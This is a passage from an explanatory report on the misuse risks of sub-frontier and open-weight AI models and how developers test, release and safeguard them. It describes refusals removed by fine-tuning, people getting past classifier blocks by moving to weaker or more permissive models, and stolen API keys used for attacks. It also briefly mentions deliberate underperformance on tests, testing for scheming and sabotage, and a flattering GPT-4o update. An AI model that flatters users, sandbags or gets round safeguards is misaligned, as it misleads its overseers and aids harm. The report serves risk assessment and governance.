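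The attackers' malware used the model through Hugging Face's hosted service, which could have cut off their access. An open-weight model is beyond anyone's control only when the abuser runs it, or a provider willing to ignore the abuse does.

### How capable open-weight models are at hacking

The Qwen case involved simple commands, but newer open-weight models can do much more. In July 2026, AISI measured their lag in cyber attack skills at 4 to 7 months. It also compared the models' costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

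| Open-weight model | Cost per task | Closed model with similar skill | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 |

On tasks that both models always solve, DeepSeek V4-Pro was about 45 times cheaper than Opus 4.5, but those are likely to be the easier tasks. On a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a cheaper Claude model that was also below the frontier. A full attempt cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $85 with Opus 4.5, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The extra attempts could be very useful to a criminal who tries 70 companies and doesn't mind which one is badly protected, though they don't help against a single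 target that the model can't break into.

AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results probably overstate what the models could do against a well-run company. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to draw out the open-weight models' full capabilities. The models' safeguards barely hindered the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but not consistently enough to stop the testers.

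The ranking soon changed. According to the technology news site The Decoder, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading US models. On a 32-step simulated attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best US models reached step 28 or 29. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks either. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, the model is much too large for a home computer, but a criminal group could rent the hardware to run it.

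### Whether models refuse

A model's capabilities matter less if it refuses to use them to help criminals. A pilot test published in July 2026 measured whether models would help with terrorism. Specialists in the field sent requests for such help to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and graded nearly 2,500 replies.

The models refused fully in 57% of cases. In another 15% they warned that the request was dangerous but answered it anyway, so counting warnings as refusals would greatly overstate how often the models withheld help. About a third of all replies gave real help beyond what an ordinary web search would have found. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but complied with about two-thirds of requests on topics such as planning and avoiding detection.

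Models also complied more often when the user gave a harmless reason, at 42% of requests compared with 17% when the stated purpose was openly harmful. Some of that difference is reasonable, since researchers and journalists ask about terrorism too. But a terrorist can lie about the purpose, and the model has no way to check.

Two of the 27 models were versions altered to remove their safeguards. They complied with 89% and 100% of requests, but had only a small effect on the overall result. If each model received about the same number of requests, the other 25 refused about 61% of the time.

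Whether a model was open or closed did not predict how safe it was in its original form. The safest were Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, followed closely by a model from the Chinese developer MiniMax. But Falcon3's score does not apply to altered copies.

The testers asked each question only once, even when a model refused, so a determined person would probably get more help than they did. The test also measured what models wrote, and an attack based on useful-looking text could still fail. One count of real cases lists more than 30 plots or attacks in which people used AI as an assistant. These cases involve at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths, but the count can't establish how many of those people would have died without the tools.

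### Why abusers choose weaker models, and why many don't

Price is the most obvious reason to choose a weaker model, but the saving is often small. Writing the French agency's 8,913 articles, at about 1,000 tokens each, would cost about $5 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and $180 with Claude Opus 5.5. Both sums are small compared with the cost of running 70 websites. Price matters much more for hacking, where a single long attempt can use 100 million tokens, though some criminals pay nothing. Anthropic describes an activist who used only stolen API keys to attack European political organisations for a month, and who got into the systems of at least 14 of 42 targets.

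Secrecy is probably the stronger reason, since no developer can monitor a model that runs on the abuser's own computer. Czybik and colleagues had their simulated criminals use local models for this reason. In a small side trial, ChatGPT produced better profiles of volunteers than the local models did, so a criminal who wants secrecy may have to accept worse results.

Safeguards on stronger models can also push people towards weaker ones. In May 2026 Anthropic found that a researcher in a country where it does not offer Claude was planning risky experiments on bird flu. Its classifiers blocked this work on its stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these gave mostly clerical help, much less than a stronger model could have. It doesn't claim that the researcher meant harm. In another case, a service for biologists automatically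 sent requests that Claude would refuse to another company's more permissive model. The first case suggests that safeguards can reduce the help people get even when they don't stop the work, but the second shows that the reduction depends on what other models are available.

Many abusers still use strong hosted models despite the monitoring. Anthropic's report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including Russian espionage, large-scale data theft and state surveillance. These operations used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Haiku models are small, but Opus 4.6 was among the best at hacking when it came out in February 2026. Anthropic found no misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities. So these abusers mostly used models somewhat below the frontier, but far stronger than anything that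 runs on a laptop.

They had good reasons to do so. Several of the operations gave the model long tasks, such as searching a stolen database or rebuilding malware after security software detected it, and weaker models are more likely to fail partway through. A hosted model also needs no hardware or technical skill to set up. Losing an account to a ban may be only a small nuisance for somebody with a supply of stolen or fake ones.

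These cases can't show whether abusers generally prefer hosted models, because Anthropic sees only what happens on its own service and chose the most notable examples for its report. It can't see a fraudster running Llama on a home computer, and neither can anyone else unless the police seize the machine. Public reports therefore probably understate the misuse of open-weight models, but there is no good way to tell by how much.

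Some operations use both hosted and local models. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the country's intelligence service, designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards and write reports on the people who use them. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, but the ban didn't affect the finished platform, which runs on local models at the agency's own site.

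## Deciding whether to release the model, and in what form

Anthropic could ban the consultant in Mali because Claude runs on computers that Anthropic controls, but nobody could cut off the intelligence agency's access to the local models at its own site. A developer decides before release how much of this control to keep. It also has to decide whether to release the model at all, and how much testing that decision warrants. The most informative tests need outside experts and a lot of time, so a developer whose model is well behind the best models will want to know whether it can skip them.

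### Finding out how much testing a model needs

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template that developers behind the frontier can adapt into their own safety policy. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The template covers only catastrophic risks, which it suggests could mean thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage. A developer who adopts it treats a model as safe in this respect if three conditions hold:

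- The model scores below a "general capability threshold" on cheap tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming.
- It scores below "pre-hazard thresholds" on cheap tests closer to the danger, such as questions about laboratory procedures or finding flaws in code.
- The developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

If any condition is not met, the developer does fuller testing. The third condition is needed because a specialised biology model could do badly on every general exam and still be dangerous.

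The template leaves the threshold scores blank but lists reference scores to help developers choose them. On ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures, human experts score 79%, OpenAI's o1-preview 73% and GPT-4o 57%. Developers are supposed to set their thresholds well below these scores, because a simple test is only a rough measure of dangerous ability.

In the fuller testing, the developer looks for tasks that a model must be able to do before it could do the dangerous thing, then tries to show that its model can't do them, even after testers have fine-tuned it and given it good tools. METR recommends this for the first model that crosses any threshold, and again for any model trained with at least four times as much effective compute (a measure that counts better methods as well as more computation). The developer should also repeat the tests at least every six months,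 since better prompts and tools can make an old model more capable. If the tests can't rule out a dangerous ability, the developer has to add safeguards or stop.

The template is undated, and its example of a general threshold is the frontier of early 2024. Hardly any new model would fall below that today. Even the version of Qwen3 that runs on a gaming graphics card roughly matched o1, which came out in December 2024. A developer now has to test nearly every model fully or raise the thresholds. It makes more sense to raise them to the level of the strongest model that full testing has shown to lack dangerous abilities than to raise them in step with the frontier, because a model that can help make a pathogen doesn't become safer when a better model appears.

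### Comparing it with a model already judged safe

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes a method called relative capability assessment in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. The developer gives the same tests to the new model and to one it has already assessed. The Forum says this is usually enough for a sub-frontier model.

The developer can use the results to argue that the new model is less capable than one judged safe without any safeguards. Or it can argue that the new model is about as capable as one judged safe with particular safeguards, and will have the same ones. The second argument generally works only for hosted models, because people who download a model can leave out its filters and train away its refusals.

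For a fair comparison, the developer should prompt both models in the same way and check that neither saw the test questions during training. It also needs to find out whether a model scored low because it lacked the ability, refused to answer, or deliberately did badly.

A comparison is less reliable when the new model is close to a dangerous level, because a small gain on a test could matter a great deal. It can also miss new kinds of ability. If a model can watch a video of someone doing laboratory work and guide them through it, its score on a written exam is a poor measure of the help it could give. For such cases, the Frontier Model Forum describes two more demanding kinds of test. In one, the developer checks whether the model has a skill that attackers need but currently lack. In the other, people attempt a harmless version of the whole task with and without the model.

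Tests of a single model also miss what people can do with several. Someone might get ideas from one model and practical instructions from another, even if neither could provide both. This matters especially for sub-frontier models because there are so many of them.

### How Anthropic treats its smaller models

In October 2025 Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, under AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), a lighter set of protections than the ASL-3 applied to its larger models Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1. ASL-3 adds classifiers to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and stronger protection against theft of the weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), then in force, tied safeguards to a model's ability to cause catastrophic harm. Alignment, meaning how far a model behaves as its developer intends, is a separate matter, and the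 *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* reports that the small model compared favourably with both larger ones on many measures of it.

In the bird flu case described earlier, Haiku 4.5 was one of the models the researcher fell back on, and Anthropic judged that the help was mostly clerical. That is consistent with its decision to give Haiku 4.5 lighter protections, though a single case can't show that the decision was right.

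Anthropic's current policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has no separate category for small models. Under the policy, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months that covers all its publicly available models, and it can analyse similar models together. A newly released model gets its own risk analysis only if it is significantly more capable than every model Anthropic has already analysed. The safety levels now describe the protections on existing models and no longer set requirements for future ones.

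Anthropic still has capability thresholds, and they don't depend on a model's size or price. One covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that reach this threshold, so a small model that became capable enough would need them too.

Anthropic (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-sized model released in June 2026, was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test of AI research, and concluded that Sonnet 5 did not cross the threshold for automating such research. This is a good argument as long as Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold either. If a stronger model has already crossed a threshold, a weaker one could also cross it, so the developer has to test the new model against the threshold itself.

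### Estimating the worst case

A developer that publishes weights has to consider what others could turn the model into. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to estimate this for gpt-oss-120b before OpenAI published it in August 2025. They fine-tuned copies of the model to stop refusing requests and to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical experts and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

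They compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" capability threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. By then, o3 was already behind the frontier, and OpenAI was treating its newer ChatGPT Agent as High in biology.

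Removing the refusals took little effort and left the model's general ability intact. The original gpt-oss and the altered copy differed most clearly on questions about the stages of making a biological weapon. The original scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered copy scored higher than human experts. A developer that tested only the original would have badly underestimated what the published weights could do.

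| Tests | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Altered gpt-oss compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, four tests run by OpenAI | One point better on one test, worse on the others | Generally the best |
| Biology, four tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio | About equal on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing |
| Hacking | No better on any test | Not compared |

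Even the altered copy did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Neither it nor o3 could break into any of the simulated networks without hints. Most of the altered copy's failures had little to do with hacking skill. It managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities already available in open-weight models. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model did about as well as the original gpt-oss. But on a new test based on unpublished laboratory procedures, even the original outscored all its rivals. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* says these findings contributed to the decision to release the model. It also says the altered model "underperforms" o3, which is accurate for OpenAI's own tests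 but overstated for SecureBio's.

The study could have overstated or understated the risk. The researchers did not fine-tune the rival models in the same way, so they probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead. But they used fairly small training datasets and simple tools, so a determined attacker might get more out of the model than they did. The Frontier Model Forum suggests treating such results as valid for a limited time, because people often find better ways to use a model soon after its release. If a later test gives a worrying result, the developer can add safeguards to a hosted model but can do very little about one that people have already downloaded.

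Few small developers could afford a study like this, but a cheaper version would still be worth doing. Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and letting the model browse the web, so a developer could test a copy with those two changes and skip the expensive specialist training.

### What Inkling added to what was already available

Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, published the weights of its Inkling model on 15 July 2026. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company called Inkling "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". It recommended Inkling mainly as a base for customers to fine-tune.

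Thinking Machines asked whether the marginal risk of publishing Inkling's weights, beyond what existing open-weight models already posed, would be material. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) says that being less capable than rival models isn't enough, since a model could also make a dangerous ability easier to use. Thinking Machines therefore considered how easily people could get and customise Inkling, and whether its ability to take in images and sound as well as text made a difference.

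It tested the model in three ways. Its own staff checked for dangerous knowledge and for replies to harmful requests, including requests made through images and audio. Four outside organisations got early access:

- Scale AI looked for general misuse.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
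- Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.

The company also fine-tuned Inkling to estimate the worst case, much as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives scores for Inkling, five other open-weight models and three closed ones. The table shows some of them.

| Test | Inkling | Best other open-weight model | Best closed model |
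|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 87.2% | 91.1% | 94.1% |
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 77.6% | 80.6% | 95.0% |
| Working in a command line (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 63.8% | 82.7% | 89.5% |
| Questions about images (MMMU Pro) | 73.5% | 79.0% | 84.2% |

On every ability test for which the card lists other open-weight models, at least one of them beat Inkling. The gap was large on command-line work, which is some evidence that Inkling also trails at hacking, since hacking needs similar skills.

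These scores support the company's conclusion only indirectly, because they come from general tests. Thinking Machines gives no figures for its tests of dangerous abilities or its fine-tuning study, so outsiders have to take its word that the results were in line with other open-weight models. The card does report that Inkling scored 78.0% on one test of resisting harmful requests, while the other open-weight models ranged from 36.0% to 77.6%. But such scores stop being relevant once someone has trained the model to stop refusing.

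The card also has no audio scores for open-weight models to compare with Inkling's, and audio is where Inkling differs most from its rivals. A model that understands speech might be useful for phone fraud, but Inkling replies only in text, so a fraudster would still need a separate program to produce the voice.

Hardware currently limits who can run Inkling. It has 975 billion parameters, and even the compressed version needs at least four of Nvidia's B300 data-centre chips. Most people would have to use it through a hosting company, which could monitor them. The limit matters less for a criminal group that can rent the chips, and it will matter less for everyone as hardware gets cheaper.

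Thinking Machines acknowledges that Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests framed as role-play, and recommends that businesses put a separate classifier around the model to catch them. This is good advice for a company that runs a public chatbot, but it does nothing about people who download the model to misuse it.

### Objections to relying on marginal risk

Marginal risk is easier to estimate than absolute risk, the total danger that a model poses. Nobody can say with any confidence how likely a model is to contribute to a catastrophe, but developers can test whether it is better at biology than a model people can already download. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes comparing a model with some baseline as generally sensible.

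They object to using competitors' models as the baseline, and especially to lowering safeguards because a competitor has weaker ones. They found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety policies referred to such comparisons. Under Meta's policy, a model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophe would not happen without "this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two companies published equally dangerous models on the same day, neither model would reach the threshold.

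One objection is that a company can't easily verify what its rivals have done. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it had not yet determined whether its own model had crossed a threshold, and it would know much less about a rival's. Rivals also keep some of their safeguards secret. This objection is weaker for Inkling, because anyone can download an open-weight rival and test its abilities and refusals.

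If a dangerous model is already available, releasing a second one adds no risk of misuse only if would-be attackers know about the first, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. These conditions are often not met. Many of the abusers that Anthropic caught were using Claude even though they could have downloaded models that nobody monitors.

Accidents are different again because they increase with the number of people who use a model. If a chatbot gives a bad reply to one in 100 users in distress, a second chatbot with the same failure rate and as many new users doubles the number of bad replies. The net harm again depends on what those users would have done otherwise, which can't be determined by comparing two models' test scores.

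Small increases in risk can add up here too. If each of ten releases raises the total risk by 5%, the total ends up 63% higher (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). The baseline for comparison can also change quickly. Twelve days after Inkling came out, Moonshot published Kimi K3, which was better at hacking than the earlier open-weight model GLM-5.2. The next developer could then use Kimi K3 as the comparison when judging whether its own model adds risk. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning about open-weight releases and recommend looking at absolute risk as well.

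Courts might not accept the argument either. Williams and colleagues compare it to that of a mine owner whose worker was exposed to asbestos in five mines, when exposure in any two would have caused the disease. Each mine's owner could say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but in some jurisdictions all of them would be liable.

Developers argue in their defence that safeguards have drawbacks, and that a company achieves little by imposing them on its own users when the same ability is freely available elsewhere. Under OpenAI's April 2025 policy, before OpenAI lowers a safeguard for this reason, it must rigorously confirm that another developer has released a system with that ability, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

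Anthropic argues more broadly that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This could well be true, but it is also convenient for a company that sells AI models. Anthropic accepts some constraints on using this argument. It promises to say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total risk. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, must both approve the risk report.

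A fixed baseline would deal with part of the problem. For example, for its threshold on help with new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing today's models with a world that has only the best AI of 2023. Against that baseline, ten successive increases of 5% show up as an increase of 63%. A developer can compare a model with its latest rivals to help show what one more release would change, and with the fixed baseline to see how much the danger has grown overall. If it has grown a lot, one developer holding back won't solve the problem, and developers or governments will have to act together.

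### Choosing between hosted, staged and open release

Publishing weights can't be undone, because every download is a complete copy that works without the developer. The developer can delete its page or change the licence for later versions, but it can't switch off copies on other people's machines. It can still withdraw or restrict a hosted model after release. OpenAI withdrew its overly flattering GPT-4o update within days, and xAI restricted Grok's image editing after a few weeks of abuse. By contrast, nobody could recall the open-source image models behind many "nudify" apps.

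A developer can host a model first and publish its weights later, but it can't do the reverse. Whether it should wait depends on how much it expects to learn. Suppose publishing a model would bring $10 million of benefits a year for three years, but has a 1% chance of causing $2 billion of harm. The expected harm is $20 million, so publishing now is worth $10 million on balance. If six months of hosted use would reveal whether the model is dangerous, waiting would lose $5 million of benefits but avoid the harm, for an expected value of nearly $25 million. If the developer would learn nothing in those six months, waiting would waste $5 million. Developers don't know these figures in practice, but the example shows why it is useful to decide in advance what to look for while the model is hosted.

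OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages in 2019. It initially withheld the full version because it feared misuse, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). It released larger versions over the following months and the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

Thinking Machines recommends widening access in stages. The developer might first offer the hosted model to a small group, including defenders who can fix weaknesses before attackers find them. It could then open the model to everyone, with monitoring, and eventually publish the weights if the evidence supports it. Thinking Machines hasn't yet said what evidence should be enough to move from one stage to the next, though it plans to publish more detail. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also proposes tiers based on demonstrated safety. Transformer's *Can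 open-weight models ever be safe?* adds that more capable models should have to meet stricter conditions.

Hosted fine-tuning is a compromise in which customers train their own version of the model on their own data, while the provider keeps the weights and can monitor use or cut off access. Thinking Machines argues that this captures most of the benefits of openness, though it has an interest in saying so because it sells such a service, called Tinker. Customers still have to send their data to the provider and trust it to keep the service running. A hospital with confidential records may want an open-weight model mainly to avoid these requirements. Hosted fine-tuning also allows more misuse than an ordinary hosted model, since users can train the model to behave differently.

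Releasing a model's weights openly has large benefits. Besides the privacy and control described earlier, Axios notes that organisations get more choice over hosting and cost. Others can also build on the model without its developer having to foresee their projects. The Dartmouth researchers built Therabot on open-weight models, and an open-weight weather model contributed to the forecasts for 38 million Indian farmers.

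Open weights help safety research too. Researchers studied them directly and discovered how easily people can remove a model's refusals. OpenAI turned gpt-oss into a set of classifiers that developers can use to check content against their own rules. Thinking Machines also argues that openness keeps the knowledge of how to train and run models from concentrating in a few companies. That benefit is harder to measure, but it doesn't depend on the model being the best available.

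If a text model is clearly weaker than several existing open-weight models, even after fine-tuning, withholding its weights usually does little to reduce catastrophic risk. The case for hosting the model instead of releasing its weights is stronger if it has an unusual ability, such as realistic image editing or specialised biology, or if it will mainly talk to children or people in distress. The developer will probably discover some of the worst replies in those conversations only after release, and will want to be able to correct them. It could also release the weights of the general model and host the version built for vulnerable users.

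### Checking which laws apply

Laws on frontier AI mostly identify models by training compute, the total number of calculations used to train them. Other laws depend on what a product does, and these apply to weak and strong models alike.

| Law | What it covers | Main duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on systemic risk | Models presumed to pose systemic risk, above 10²⁵ operations | Assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | August 2025 |
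| California SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for developers with revenue over $500 million | Publish a report on each new model, report critical incidents; larger developers also publish a safety framework | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Models above 10²⁶ operations, from developers with revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
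| California SB 243 | Companion chatbots, whatever the compute | Have a procedure for suicidal users, remind known minors to take breaks | January 2026 |
| New York's AI companion law | AI companions, whatever the compute | Detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to help, remind users that they are not talking to a person | November 2025 |

The EU's threshold is a tenth of the American ones, so a model can be below the frontier and still face the EU's strictest rules for general-purpose models. Inkling may be an example. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token. Inkling uses 41 billion of its parameters for each token, so it would cross the EU's threshold after about 41 trillion training tokens and the American ones after about 410 trillion. Its model card doesn't list the number of tokens it was trained on. Alibaba trained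 Qwen3 on about 36 trillion, so Inkling could be on either side of the EU's threshold but is very probably below the American ones.

A developer can argue that a model above the EU's threshold poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it as posing such a risk. Developers of smaller general-purpose models still have some basic duties, such as documenting the model and having a copyright policy, though the Act exempts open-source models from part of the documentation. A business that fine-tunes someone else's model normally takes on these duties only if it uses more than about a third of the original training compute, which very few would.

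Compute is an imperfect measure of danger. As Maldonado pointed out, distillation can give a small model much of a larger one's ability with far less computation. As training methods improve, models below the threshold will also gain abilities that once required a model above it. But a developer can calculate compute before training ends, and a regulator can check it without anyone having to agree on what counts as a dangerous ability.

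The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. It treats "similarly safe or safer" models more lightly, much as the Frontier Model Forum's comparison does. The developer picks a reference model whose risks are acceptable, usually one that has already had a full assessment. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on a set of quick tests, create no materially different ways of causing serious harm, and have no other known differences that would increase the risk. If it meets these conditions for a particular risk, the developer doesn't need outside evaluators to test for that risk.

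The developer must know the reference model well, which normally rules out a rival's closed model. That answers part of GovAI's criticism, since the developer can't rely on guesses about what a competitor has done. The Code does allow some comparison with competitors on security. Williams and colleagues read its sixth commitment as letting developers judge security risks relative to open models, since guarding a model's weights against theft does little good if anyone can download a better model for free. They are less sure whether the Code allows the same reasoning for other safeguards.

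For many businesses that use sub-frontier models, the laws on particular products matter more than any of this. California's SB 243 applies to whoever offers a companion chatbot to the public, so a start-up that builds a companion app on a small downloaded model has to comply, even if the model's developer has no duties under SB 53. The law's definition of a companion chatbot depends on whether the system can meet a user's social needs, so it may include some general chatbots. People harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. A tool that diagnoses patients may need approval as a medical device, and the EU has special rules for AI that marks exams or screens job applicants. None of these laws exempts models behind the frontier.

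## Setting what the model will and will not do

Once a developer decides to release a model, it must decide how the model should respond to requests. The model can err by helping someone do harm, such as by writing a fake bank message for a fraudster. It can also err by refusing a harmless request (over-refusal), such as a nurse's question about the maximum dose of a painkiller.

Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse, train it to help within limits, or give it a system prompt. Earlier measures generally cost more and are harder for other people to undo.

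### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Language models learn most of what they know from huge collections of text, so a developer can try to keep a model ignorant of a dangerous subject by removing text about it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) with knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and far below the frontier, and filtered the text for some of them.

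Their filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen". About 92% of documents pass this check and go straight into the training data. A small classifier then checks the rest and removes those about dangerous biology. Filtering takes less than 1% of the computation used to train the model. For the longest phase of training, the researchers instead removed every document the word list caught, which was 8.4% of the total and included many harmless documents.

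The researchers then asked the models questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but not dangerous in itself. They first had to revise the test, because anyone could score 46% on the original four-option questions by always picking the longest answer. On a version where the models could not compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. On tests of unrelated knowledge and common sense, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

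The main advantage of filtering is that it is hard to undo. The researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, and the models showed substantial resistance for up to 10,000 training steps. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. But the attack took only 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which would cost about $100 if each chip rents for $3 an hour. A well-funded group could afford to continue much longer.

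Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. A filtered model with web search could therefore find some of the information that was filtered out of its training data, although its user could run the same search. Circuit breaking, which trains a model so that dangerous text scrambles its internal processing, made the models much worse at using such passages. None of the defences tested withstood fine-tuning combined with a helpful passage.

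Later work suggests that filtering suits some dangers better than others. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes from several studies that filtering can remove knowledge of a whole scientific field, but doesn't durably prevent toxic language or compliance with harmful requests. It has also failed for some narrow scientific topics. Hacking is a harder case because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Filtering didn't work well for gpt-oss either, according to the worst-case study by Wallace and colleagues. Developers rarely publish how much they filtered or how, so it is hard to tell why filtering works for one model and not another.

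A developer may not discover that its training-data filter failed until the end of a long training run, and would then have to pay for another one. A business that downloads a finished model can't filter the data it was trained on. Filtering also makes a model less useful to some legitimate users, such as a vaccine laboratory that needs information about dangerous viruses. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider of a hosted model could give trusted users a separate database of the missing material.

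### Training the model to refuse

Refusal training comes after a model has learned from its main collection of text. The developer typically shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals, then has people or other models score its replies and trains it towards the ones with high scores. This takes far less computation than training a new model, so the developer can repeat the process whenever a gap is found. Deciding what the model should refuse, and writing enough examples of requests to refuse and requests to answer, often takes more effort than the training itself.

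Training a model to refuse leaves the dangerous knowledge in its weights. A little more training can undo the refusals, as OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss showed. Casper and colleagues note that people have already shared thousands of open-weight text models altered to disable their safeguards.

Even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models on Wikipedia text that had nothing to do with weapons, and circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while models trained on filtered data still lacked the dangerous knowledge. A clinic that fine-tunes a model to summarise referral letters could unknowingly make it more likely to answer dangerous questions, because the summaries would look fine. The clinic should repeat its safety tests after fine-tuning, even if the original model passed them.

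*ALTSTEER* (2026) cites research suggesting that models often learn the outward form of a refusal instead of how to produce a safe answer. A user who rewords the request may then get the full answer, and someone with a good reason for asking may get a refusal with no explanation or safer alternative.

### Helping within limits

Before GPT-5, OpenAI used refusal training, which taught its models to assess a request and then either answer fully or decline. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes the approach OpenAI adopted with GPT-5 in August 2025, which trains the model to assess its own answer instead and to give as much help as it safely can.

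Suppose someone asks how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. The person could be a worried parent or someone planning suicide, and nothing in the message shows which. If a model is trained only to answer or refuse, either response could be wrong. A model trained to give safe completions could state the maximum dose on the label, list the symptoms that need urgent care and explain how to reach a poison centre, without describing how to take a fatal overdose. This reply is useful to the parent and relatively safe for someone planning suicide.

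The training has two stages. The model first learns from examples in which it reasons about OpenAI's written policies. It then gets rewards for helpful replies and penalties for unsafe ones, with larger penalties for more dangerous replies. If every violation brought the same penalty, a slightly careless answer would bring as large a penalty as a weapon recipe. The model can also earn a reward for indirect help, such as suggesting a safer way to reach the same goal.

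OpenAI found that GPT-5, which it trained using safe completions, was safer and much more helpful than its earlier model o3 on requests with both good and bad uses. GPT-5's mistakes were also less severe. GPT-5 was a more capable model, which could explain some of the difference, but OpenAI's controlled experiments also favoured safe completions and are better evidence for the method. These results don't establish how well the method works in a small model, which may know too little to recognise which detail of an answer is dangerous.

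Someone could combine several harmless-looking partial answers into a harmful one, a risk that refusals don't carry. *ALTSTEER* proposes a compromise for requests that a model should clearly refuse. The model still refuses, but adjusting its internal activity as it writes steers it towards explaining why and offering an alternative.

Fine-tuning probably removes safe completions at least as easily as it removes refusals, because developers train both behaviors late and the model still contains the information left out of its answers.

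### System prompts

A system prompt is the quickest of these measures to change and usually the cheapest. The model processes it with every request, but this costs little. At Claude Haiku 5.5's standard price, a 2,000-token system prompt adds $200 to the cost of a million short requests, or about $20 if the provider stores the prompt and charges the reduced rate for reusing it.

A system prompt can have a large effect on a model's behavior. Anthropic (2026) tested how often Claude Sonnet 5.5 acknowledges other points of view when someone asks for help with one side of a political issue. The same model did so 41% of the time through the API with no system prompt, and 60% of the time on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes an instruction to treat different views fairly.

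A developer can also use a system prompt to fix a problem it finds late. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models, and Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the claude.ai system prompt. Anthropic also found that safety instructions in the system prompt improved Claude Opus 5's replies to harmful requests, in both single questions and longer conversations.

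But these repairs protect only the people who use that app. A start-up that builds a companion on the same model through the API has to write its own instructions to get similar protection. It could borrow from the system prompt that Haiku 5.5 uses on claude.ai, which Anthropic publishes. People who run an open-weight model themselves can delete the system prompt without any fine-tuning.

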